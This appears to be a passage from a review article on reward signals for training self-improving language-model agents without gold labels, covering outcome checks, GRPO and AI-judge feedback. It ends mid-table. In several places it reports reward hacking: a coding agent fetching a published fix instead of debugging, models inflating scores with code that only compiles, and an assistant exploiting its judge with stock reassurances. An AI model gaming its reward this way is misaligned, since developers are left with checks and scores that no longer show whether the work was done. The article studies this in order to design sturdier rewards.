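# Reward signals for self-improving language model agents without gold labels: task outcomes and AI feedback

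## Training an agent when there is no answer key

A self-improving language model agent trains on its own attempts at tasks. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or acting in an environment such as a simulated shop. Developers usually train agents with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each attempt, a number that should be higher for better attempts. They can take this reward from gold labels, which are answers or ratings trusted as correct, usually because people produced or checked them. Where gold labels are scarce, developers use two substitutes. An outcome reward records only whether the agent completed the task correctly, as determined by a check outside the model, such as a test suite or a proof checker. AI feedback is a reward that a model produces, either by judging a response or by measuring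 how confident the model being trained is or how much its answers agree with each other.

### Why gold labels run short

A legal memo or research report has no answer key like a school mathematics problem does, so its gold label has to come from the judgment of specialists. *Thomson* (2026) describes a workflow for collecting the expert labels that developers use to validate AI judges. Annotators start with a calibration batch filled with edge cases so that likely disagreements surface early. If two annotators still disagree after trying to reconcile their answers, a neutral quality-check expert steps in, so one contested label can take up the time of three specialists.

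Specialists are expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, mostly heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single training task. That price includes an automatic grader, so developers who replace the answer key with a program still have to pay for expertise, much of it now for designing the task and the grader.

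More money would not solve the whole problem either. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, point out that once a model matches or passes its labellers, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. Errors found in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, give this some support. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised release a month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original set. A researcher may spend days on such problems, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate in easier material.

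Specialists also struggle to check work by other people or models. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers asked PhD-level experts to verify claims in AI-written research reports. Hidden among them were claims whose status the researchers already knew, including authentic sentences with an inserted error. The researchers concluded that expert verification was unreliable.

Agreement among models is not enough reason to overrule the answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged the questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the gold label. An automated reviewer found the label wrong in 238 cases, about 24 percent of those flagged. In 65 percent, it found that the label was right and the models' shared answer was wrong. On these questions, the models' consensus was useful for finding wrong labels but would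 have been a poor replacement for the key.

### Attempt, reward, update

Barber and Denain describe the basic cycle. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights so that successful strategies become more likely. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They treat an agent as the weights of its model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Each cycle runs the agent on some tasks, draws a learning signal from the run, and makes a lasting change to the weights or the scaffold. A conversation history discarded when the task ends does not count as improvement.

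An agent can improve by rewriting only its notes or instructions while its weights stay frozen. This is faster and easier to undo than updating the weights, which takes more resources and affects everything the model does. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys agents that improve through written feedback. One of them, Reflexion, reached 91 percent on the coding benchmark HumanEval through written self-reflection alone. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats what is updated and where the feedback comes from as independent choices, so the same test result can lead to a weight update or a new line in the agent's notes.

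Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the last. The loop can still use outside judges, reward models and automatic checks.

When the update changes the model's weights, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses or actions. For a chatbot answering one question, an episode is one prompt, one response and one reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an agent, whose every action can change what it observes next. The agent may receive a reward when it completes the task, with or without smaller rewards for progress along the way. If the only reward comes after forty steps, it doesn't show which steps mattered.

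### Fabricated labels or known outcomes

Wang, Sun and colleagues made an early attempt to formalise the choice of reward in *In-Memory Learning* (March 2024), which distinguished two situations for an agent without human-labelled data. If fabricated labels such as AI feedback are available, the reward is a real number. Otherwise the agent can know only whether its outcome was correct, so the reward is 1 or 0. The researchers justified the second case by arguing that it is often clear whether a solution has completed a task, even when nobody has written down the right answer.

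They tested that second case on a puzzle. Each of 3,200 samples described an imaginary creature by ten features, such as size or activity, and the agent had to assign the creature to one of four classes with uninformative names like "Creature A". Two of the features determined the class, and the other eight were distractors. The models' weights stayed frozen. An agent began with notes that read "no idea", worked through a batch of 320 descriptions, summarised what the descriptions in each class had in common, and revised its notes before the next batch.

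GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B improved over successive rounds. Llama-2-13B gained only a little, and Llama-2-7B improved at first but later declined. These models are now outdated, but the reasons they struggled are still instructive. When given correct notes, GPT-3.5 classified 93 percent of the descriptions correctly and Llama-2-7B only 37 percent, so the smaller model could barely use good notes even if it had them. When Llama-2-7B merged two sets of notes, accuracy fell on average about four points below the worse of the two, though the spread across trials was three times that. Several models, including GPT-3.5, also lapsed into copying their old notes when new examples contradicted them. The reward caused none of these problems, which shows that an agent can receive a perfectly accurate signal and still fail to improve from it.

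The signal was accurate because a program compared each answer, by exact match, with the class that the researchers' own rule assigned to the description. That class serves as a gold label. In a four-way choice, a reward of 1 reveals the label, since it confirms the agent's answer. The agents learned without human labelling in the sense that no person annotated the 3,200 samples one by one, but their training still relied on an answer key.

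### What form the reward takes, and what decides it

The 2024 formula also ties together two separate choices. The reward can be a grade on a scale or a plain yes or no, and either a model or a check outside the model can decide it. Practitioners have used all four combinations.

ALFWorld and WebShop, where *R³L* (2026) trains agents, give rewards that don't depend on a model's opinion. ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, returns 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. WebShop, a simulated online shop, returns a score such as the percentage of product attributes the agent matched. Other methods use a model's opinion. Ren and colleagues describe filters that keep a line of reasoning for training when the model's repeated attempts agree on its answer, in the simplest version by majority vote. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a language model marks a response against a checklist of requirements,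 and the average becomes the reward.

| | Yes or no | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| **A check outside the model decides** | ALFWorld: did the agent reach the goal? | WebShop: what share of the attributes did it match? |
| **A model decides** | Majority vote: is this the answer the model gives most often? | Checklist: what share of the requirements does the judge mark as met? |

Wang and colleagues covered the top left and bottom right cells. The other two matter because the form of a reward and the authority that assigns it raise different problems. Grades distinguish between attempts that a yes-or-no reward would count equally as failures, which helps early in training, but *Soft-SVeRL* notes that partial credit can also reward an incomplete answer. Both points hold whether the grade comes from a shop simulator or a judge. Moving the decision from a program to a model raises a separate problem,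 because the model may be wrong.

Some outside checks still need gold labels. Training on such checks is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) defines as comparing each output with a reference solution. For the mathematics problems in *R³L*, a software library likewise compares the final answer with a known one. A proof checker needs no reference solution, and ALFWorld needs only a stated goal. A reward is "verifiable" if a machine can decide it, regardless of how much human knowledge went into the check beforehand.

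The number in every cell is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the quality it stands for. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that relying on a proxy is unavoidable, because people often cannot state everything they want until a counterexample exposes an omission. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not achieve, or that damage, the intended goal. For coding agents, the paper treats it as a special case of a false positive, a wrong or bad response that the check or judge accepts. An ordinary false positive passes because the tests are incomplete, whereas in a hack the agent actively exploits a loophole, for example by fetching the published fix from the internet instead of debugging the program.

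The same team rates the available signals on three properties: whether they can be used at scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they withstand optimisation. Tests scale well and withstand optimisation fairly well, but they capture little of the user's intent. AI judges capture more but are easier to exploit. Human experts fail only on scale, which is why a substitute is needed. People who build training tasks seem to share the concern about exploitation. Those whom Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality.

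### How a reward changes the policy

Much current work on training with these rewards uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Each response *i* then gets an advantage:

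advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much one step can change those likelihoods. Successes are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If one of eight attempts succeeds, with rewards of 0 or 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure has one of about −0.38. If six succeed, each success has an advantage of only about 0.58 and each failure has one of about −1.73. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

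Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It also erases the scale of the reward. If a judge gives seven responses 0.80 and the eighth 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures, even if the 0.01 difference is noise. The usual outcome version of GRPO also applies one advantage to an agent's whole attempt, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the decisive step.

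The advantage describes a single push. Where repeated pushing leads depends on what holds the policy back, and the standard restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this round of training. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the reference. It is zero when the two are identical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly:

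π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete response. π(y | x) is the probability that the optimal policy gives to y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference policy, and r(x, y) is the reward. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula follows because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained policy and the distribution on the right. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the distribution on the right is the optimal policy.

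The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also notes. If the reference model answers correctly 20 percent of the time and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, accuracy rises to about 65 percent with a β of 0.5 and to more than 99.9 percent with a β of 0.1. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

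The formula is an idealisation because it assumes that the policy can represent any output distribution. Some training runs also drop the penalty altogether. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, omits it from GRPO training to encourage exploration. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on whatever scores highest, which is roughly where optimisation without the penalty is heading.

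The same multiplication applies to errors in the reward. Suppose 10 percent of the reference model's responses are correct, another 2 percent are wrong but pass a yes-or-no check, and the check rejects the rest. Correct and falsely accepted responses are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays at five to one. With a small β, accuracy rises from 10 percent to about 83 percent, while false positives rise from 2 percent to almost 17. If a judge instead gives those wrong responses 1.0 and the correct ones 0.9, a β of 0.02 turns this small difference into a factor of about 148 in the odds favoring the wrong responses. Correct responses then go from a five-to-one majority to roughly one in thirty.

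## Rewarding completed tasks

### One training step

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs in public software projects. The tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent starts with the bug report and a copy of the project in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without internet access. It opens files, edits them and runs tests by issuing one command at a time and reading the output before issuing the next. When the agent submits its fix, it receives a reward of 1 if the project's test suite passes and 0 otherwise.

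GRPO turns this reward into an update by having the policy attempt the same bug several times, each time from a fresh copy of the project. If two of eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the commands in the two successful attempts a little more likely and those in the other six a little less likely. The updated policy then attempts the next batch of tasks.

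The check has to examine what the agent did, since the agent's own report may be wrong. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent has 20 turns to write a program that a proof checker accepts. The training system takes the score from its own record of what the checker returned, so the agent cannot raise its score by claiming success. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that builds web pages can run a lenient version of some checks while it works, but the final graders run outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot reach them.

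### Where the check comes from

Nobody has to grade attempts during this training step, but people may have done a lot of work beforehand, depending on the kind of check.

Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and check its result against the expected one. The tests in SWE-bench come from the projects themselves, so the developers had already decided what counts as correct behaviour. Where no such tests exist, specialists can write them. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks built by experts. For the 700 tasks in which the agent works in a terminal, experts also wrote hidden programs to grade the result. Nobody rated the model's attempts, but the reward still depended on expert judgment about every task. The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points.

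For agents that operate ordinary software, the check can inspect the application's saved state, for example to see whether the database contains the right booking. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical interfaces, requires every such check to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference version of the completed task. This rule catches checks that reward an agent for doing nothing or that reject the known solution. It can't show that a check matches the instruction, so a second stage tries to break the checks and repairs them. *UI-Mate* automates both stages because the instruction, the starting state and the reward all have to agree, which makes these tasks laborious to write by hand.

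A proof checker can confirm that each step of a new proof follows from the rules, but someone still has to state what the agent should prove. A correct proof of the wrong statement earns full reward. Puzzles and games require the least human work per task. Once a programmer has written the rules of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the same code can check solutions to any number of levels.

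At the other extreme, the reward depends on a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, unit tests, proof checking, database lookups and games as areas for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but its reward formula compares each response with a known answer. That formula fits a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, but a game needs only a rule for who won, not a reference answer.

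| Outcome check | What people usually supply | Does each task need its own gold label? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The question and its correct answer | Yes |
| Unit tests | Tests that define correct behaviour | Often, as expected results inside the tests |
| Saved application state | The desired end state, or a program that recognises it | Often, as the end state |
| Proof checker | The statement to prove | No, but the statement must express what people want |
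| Puzzle or game rules | The rules, written once | No |

An outcome reward needs no gold labels when general rules can determine whether a result is correct, without anyone working out the right result for each task. By that standard, much of RLVR reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it. A person still has to write an answer or a test suite for each task, though each one can be used to grade thousands of attempts.

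### Imitating successes and learning from failures

The simplest way to use an outcome reward is to discard failed attempts and train on the rest. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. The resulting model scored 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of crowdsourced multiple-choice questions. GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone scored 12.5 points lower, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73 percent.

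STaR removed the need for people to write out the reasoning, but it used the known answers to 9,741 training questions. Improvement also stopped once the model could not solve any new questions, because failed attempts contributed nothing to training. STaR therefore showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This step needs the gold label itself, because feedback that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the correct one.

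*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a related method, ReST-EM, to mathematics and code. ReST-EM also uses a reward to train a model on its own outputs, and it improved performance with much less compute than pre-training requires. For each new kind of task, though, people would need to collect a moderately large set of problems and design or train a reward function.

Policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, can use the failures as well. In its basic form, each attempt pushes the policy by

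reward × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt

where the gradient is the direction of change that would make the attempt more likely. With rewards of 0 and 1, every failure drops out of this formula, which is why Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to policy-gradient training. In GRPO a failure still counts, because subtracting the group's average gives it a negative value whenever another attempt in the group succeeds.

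Subtracting the baseline mainly reduces noise, which matters when each update rests on only a few attempts. It doesn't extract a new kind of information from failures. If the baseline does not depend on the attempt itself, the average direction of the basic update stays the same, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own attempts. On easy tasks where all eight attempts succeed, the subtraction also leaves GRPO with no training signal, while STaR still trains on those attempts.

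Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, tried training on customer-service conversations with and without the failures. Their environment, ToolWOZ, has 7,849 scenarios in which an agent uses seven tools, such as a train search, to help a simulated customer find or book restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. Each scenario lists goal calls, the tool calls a successful agent should make, and each earns an equal share of the reward.

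Their training method, JOSH, searches for a successful conversation. At each turn the agent produces two responses, and GPT-4o, playing the customer, replies to both. The conversation keeps splitting until there are eight branches. As soon as the agent makes a goal call in one branch, JOSH drops the others and continues from that point. Once the agent has made all the goal calls, the turns on the successful path become good examples, and alternative turns that branched off it without earning any reward become bad examples.

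The researchers ran this search on 926 training conversations, at a cost of about $102 for Llama-3-8B, and kept the 631 that reached every goal without errors. They then measured how often the agent made every goal call in a test conversation:

| Llama-3-8B | Conversations with every goal call made |
|---|---|
| Before training | 34% |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 45% |
| JOSH, good turns only | 50% |
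| JOSH, good and bad turns | 59% |

The extra nine points suggest that the bad turns helped, although the two JOSH versions also used different training algorithms and settings. Some of the improvement came from learning the required format, as the share of conversations with a wrongly formatted tool call fell from 25 to 1 percent in the best version. Stronger models had less to gain. GPT-4o, in its best set-up, rose from 83.1 to 84 percent on ToolWOZ. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, which checks the final state of a database, it rose from 65.2 to 66 percent.

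Lattimer and colleagues presented JOSH as self-improvement without human feedback. Nobody rated the agent's conversations, but every ToolWOZ scenario still had an answer key, because the goal calls came from MultiWOZ, an older dataset of human conversations that lists the user's goals for each one.

### When the model writes the tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without human-written questions or answers. The same model writes small Python programs and inputs as the proposer and answers questions about them as the solver. Running the code supplies the correct answers.

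The solver answers three kinds of question. In the first, it gets a program and an input and must predict the output. In the second, it gets a program and an output and must find an input that produces that output. Any such input is correct. In the third, it gets several input-output pairs with a short description and must write the program, which must also work on pairs the solver was not given. Before using a task, the system checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky software packages, and gives the same output twice.

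The proposer needs a reason to write useful tasks, so its reward depends on how the solver does. If *s* is the share of the solver's trial attempts that succeed, then

proposer's reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise

A task that the solver gets right once in eight tries earns a reward of 0.875, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. Both roles are also penalized for badly formatted responses.

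Absolute Zero started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, Absolute Zero averaged 39.1, lower than the 45.8 of the best mathematics-trained model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the overall average by 3.2 points, while training on curated mathematics problems raised it by 4.5.

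Absolute Zero comes close to an outcome reward without gold labels. People supplied the Python interpreter, the three question formats and the model's original training data, but no answers for this round of training. The method works because the questions are about what a program does, so the answers can be checked by running code in the interpreter. This check cannot show whether a program does what a customer wanted.

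DeepSeek's technical report on a recent model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shows how a leading developer tries to automate tasks closer to real work. The company defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. Its coding tasks start from public GitHub projects or from coding sessions that employees and outside partners shared. Several agents then build each task:

1. One agent decides whether the project can run in a container and whether a program can verify the work. It picks a starting point and writes evaluation points. Some must fail before the change and pass afterwards, and others must keep passing throughout.
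2. A separate agent prepares the environment and the tests and removes traces that could reveal the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task. An inspection agent reviews their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the tests and the description, and ways to cheat.
4. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and sends it through verification again.

DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks, rewarding it for the tasks' difficulty and correctness. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and attributes essentially all of the gains at this stage to better tasks and environments.

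This saves a great deal of human work, but the outcome reward now depends partly on models' judgment. A program still determines whether an attempt passes, and models decide what it tests and whether the test is fair. If they misread the task, every attempt is scored with the same mistake. The employees' sessions and complaints about failures keep the tasks tied to real needs, but they don't supply correct answers.

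### When almost every attempt fails

An accurate check is of little use if the agent never passes it. Suppose a policy completes a task 1 percent of the time and makes eight independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

so about 92 percent of groups contain only failures and teach the policy nothing. On average the policy would need about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to produce one group with a success in it. Each of those attempts may involve dozens of commands and several runs of a test suite.

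The share of groups that contain a success rises quickly with the success rate. At a 3 percent success rate, about 22 percent of groups of eight contain a success, and at 10 percent about 57 percent do. At 50 percent, more than 99 percent of groups contain both successes and failures. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) therefore adjusts the difficulty of training environments to the current policy. In one example, it made a command-line task harder, which put the predicted success rate at 49.7 percent. In another, the policy's estimated success rate on a file-merging task was 100 percent, so a close paraphrase of that task would have taught it little. Absolute Zero's proposer, in contrast, receives the highest reward for tasks that the solver solves only rarely. Those tasks may be worth learning, but small groups of attempts at them often contain no success.

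Rare rewards can also destabilise training. Lattimer and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on the goal-call reward alone, using PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, and the policy quickly broke down. Spreading the reward back over earlier turns did not help. Training worked only after they added a reward of 0.1 for every correctly formatted turn, which the model could earn long before it learned to complete a booking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes stalled or failing training as a general problem for agents with long tasks and sparse rewards.

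Partial credit can, however, make a rising reward harder to interpret. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and earned some reward for code that compiled but failed verification. The average reward rose quickly, but the paper notes that this did not show the model had become better at writing verified code, since it could also raise its score by producing more code that only compiled.

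### Finding the step that mattered

Even when an attempt succeeds, a single final reward reinforces its wasted steps along with the useful ones. In a failed attempt, the reward discourages a correct diagnosis along with the edit that broke the program. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Repetition eventually helps, because useful actions appear more often in successful attempts than useless ones do, but it can take a lot of data. If one choice early in a task leads to success 60 percent of the time and the alternative 50 percent, it takes roughly 400 attempts with each to detect the difference reliably. An agent makes many such choices in one attempt, and the final reward combines all their effects.

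One remedy is to reward each step by the estimated progress after it minus the estimated progress before it. When the training system adds these rewards over a whole attempt, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving only the last minus the first. An agent that wanders for most of the attempt can therefore get the same total as one that advances steadily. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* keeps a single final reward partly for this reason, and partly because its researchers consider that reward the hardest to exploit. Progress rewards become useful when the algorithm also compares individual steps.

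*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, called RePro. The agent estimates its progress at each step as it works, then estimates it again after the attempt, when it can see the full record and the outcome. It earns rewards for completing the task, for increases in the later estimates, and for agreement between the two sets of estimates. The algorithm then compares whole attempts, as well as actions that the agent took after identical observations in different attempts.

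Hindsight seems to matter when assessing an agent's progress. In a pilot study on the simulated shop WebShop, asking GPT-5.1 to assess its progress as it worked lowered its success rate from 42.8 to 36.3 percent. Showing it examples it had annotated after the outcome was known raised the rate to 47.3 percent. In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues compared RePro with reinforcement learning that only prompted the agent to estimate its progress. RePro's average success rate on WebShop was 9 percentage points higher for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 11.6 points higher for one with 3 billion and 5.8 points higher for one with 7 billion.

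The progress rewards account for only part of the gain. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the agent on successful attempts that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, had annotated with progress estimates. Their best WebShop results separate the effect of this preparation:

| Training method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-comparing reinforcement learning (GiGPO) | 68.0% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
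| The same, after fine-tuning on annotated attempts | 75.0% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| RePro | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.4% |

About half of the improvement over the first row comes from the fine-tuning, which relied on help from an outside model. Each score is the best from its run and was measured on 256 test tasks, so it has a sampling error of roughly 2.5 points. RePro's later progress estimates separated successes from failures much better than the baseline's, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, since the agent knew the outcome when it made them. These estimates are a form of AI feedback, which RePro anchors to an outcome reward.

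*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes Caddie, a method that trains a second model to advise an agent whose own weights stay frozen. The training system stops the agent at a random point in a task and has the advisor write 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent continues from that point once with each. The reward for each piece of advice is whether the agent completes the task, not a model's estimate of how much progress a step made. GRPO-style training then favours the advice that led to success. All 16 continuations share the same past, so differences between them come from the advice and from chance in what follows. The method discards groups in which every continuation gets the same reward.

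The same model, with 4 billion parameters, served as the agent and as the starting point for the advisor. The tests included MuSiQue, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages, and ALFWorld, the simulated household.

| Advisor | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Same small model, untrained as an advisor | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
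| Kimi K3, a much larger model | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

Training on outcomes made the small advisor more useful than the much larger one, though only slightly with Wikipedia search. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, training the agent itself worked at least as well, reaching a 49.7 percent success rate. An advisor trained for that agent then raised the rate to 63.6 percent, so the gains from the two kinds of training can add up. Judging success on MuSiQue still requires reference answers, but Caddie removes the need for labels on individual steps or examples of good advice.

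Caddie also needs an environment that can return to exactly the same state 16 times, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a live website. It suits only tasks that require ongoing interaction, because on a self-contained mathematics problem the advisor can earn the full reward by solving the problem itself and telling the agent to copy the answer.

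## Rewarding what a model judges to be good

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), developers prompt a language model to act as a judge and turn its verdicts into rewards. This lets them train without collecting human ratings on tasks where no test suite can judge the result, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source or a refusal is polite. Developers also use RLAIF for tasks that have a right outcome but no program to recognise it, such as many web tasks.

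### From a judgment to a number

A judge can compare two responses, score a single response, or grade it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried both comparisons and scores in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

To compare two responses, the researchers give the judge a prompt containing the task, the responses numbered 1 and 2, and a request to pick the better one. They take the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescale them to add up to one. They then swap the responses, run the judge again and average each response's two probabilities, because judges tend to favour a response for its position. If response A gets a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65.

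This label describes a pair, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a network that gives a single response a score. Its training moves the scores towards values that reproduce the judge's preferences through the formula

probability that A is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A label of 0.65 corresponds to scoring A about 0.62 higher than B. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every new response, and the judge is no longer used.

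Even with capable judges, each pair of answers needs to be judged in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed, compared with 32 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Some methods use comparisons without a reward model. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes four responses to a prompt, which form six pairs, and judges each pair four times, twice in each order. A response's reward is its number of wins divided by all 24 judgments, before an adjustment that favours shorter answers. These unadjusted rewards range from 0 to 0.5, because each response appears in only 12 judgments, but GRPO's rescaling removes this limit. The method raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 52.4 to 59.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge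 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

Scoring responses one at a time is cheaper. Four responses form only six pairs, but 16 form 120. In their scoring method, Lee and colleagues prompt the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and again use its probabilities instead of its written answer. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the rating is

6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1

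which becomes a reward of about 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that single scores can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that they are likely to shift more than comparisons do if developers change the judge.

A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and

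reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the task is to explain a drug trial to a patient. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to saying whether the drug worked, 3 to naming the most common side effect and 2 to avoiding jargon. A response that says the drug worked in plain language but omits the side effect gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. One that names the side effect in plain language but never says whether the drug worked gets 0.5. If the judge wrongly marks the missing result as present, the second response gets 1.0 and outscores the first. The rubric lets developers see which criterion the judge got wrong, but the score still depends on the judge reading the response correctly. Whoever sets the weights also decides how much plain language can make up for missing information.

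### From written principles to self-judging

RLAIF began as a way to make a chatbot less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to handle harmful requests without human labels identifying harmful responses. They started with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a written principle and then rewrote the answer. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced the policy for the next stage.

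This policy then answered each harmful prompt twice. A separate model received both answers and one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and its probabilities for the two answers became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 harmlessness labels and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Labels that kept the judge's uncertainty by recording its probabilities worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, even its unrounded probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results.

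Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. However, the comparison was biased towards AI feedback, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. AI feedback also had a practical advantage, since Bai and colleagues could change what they rewarded by rewriting a principle, whereas changing the human labels would have meant collecting them again. With too much training, the assistant began adding stock reassurances to its replies, an early sign that a policy can exploit its judge.

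Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit and to hold helpful conversations. Human annotators then compared each trained model with its supervised starting point, the model before reinforcement learning:

| Source of the reward | Trained summariser preferred | Trained assistant preferred |
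|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 64% |
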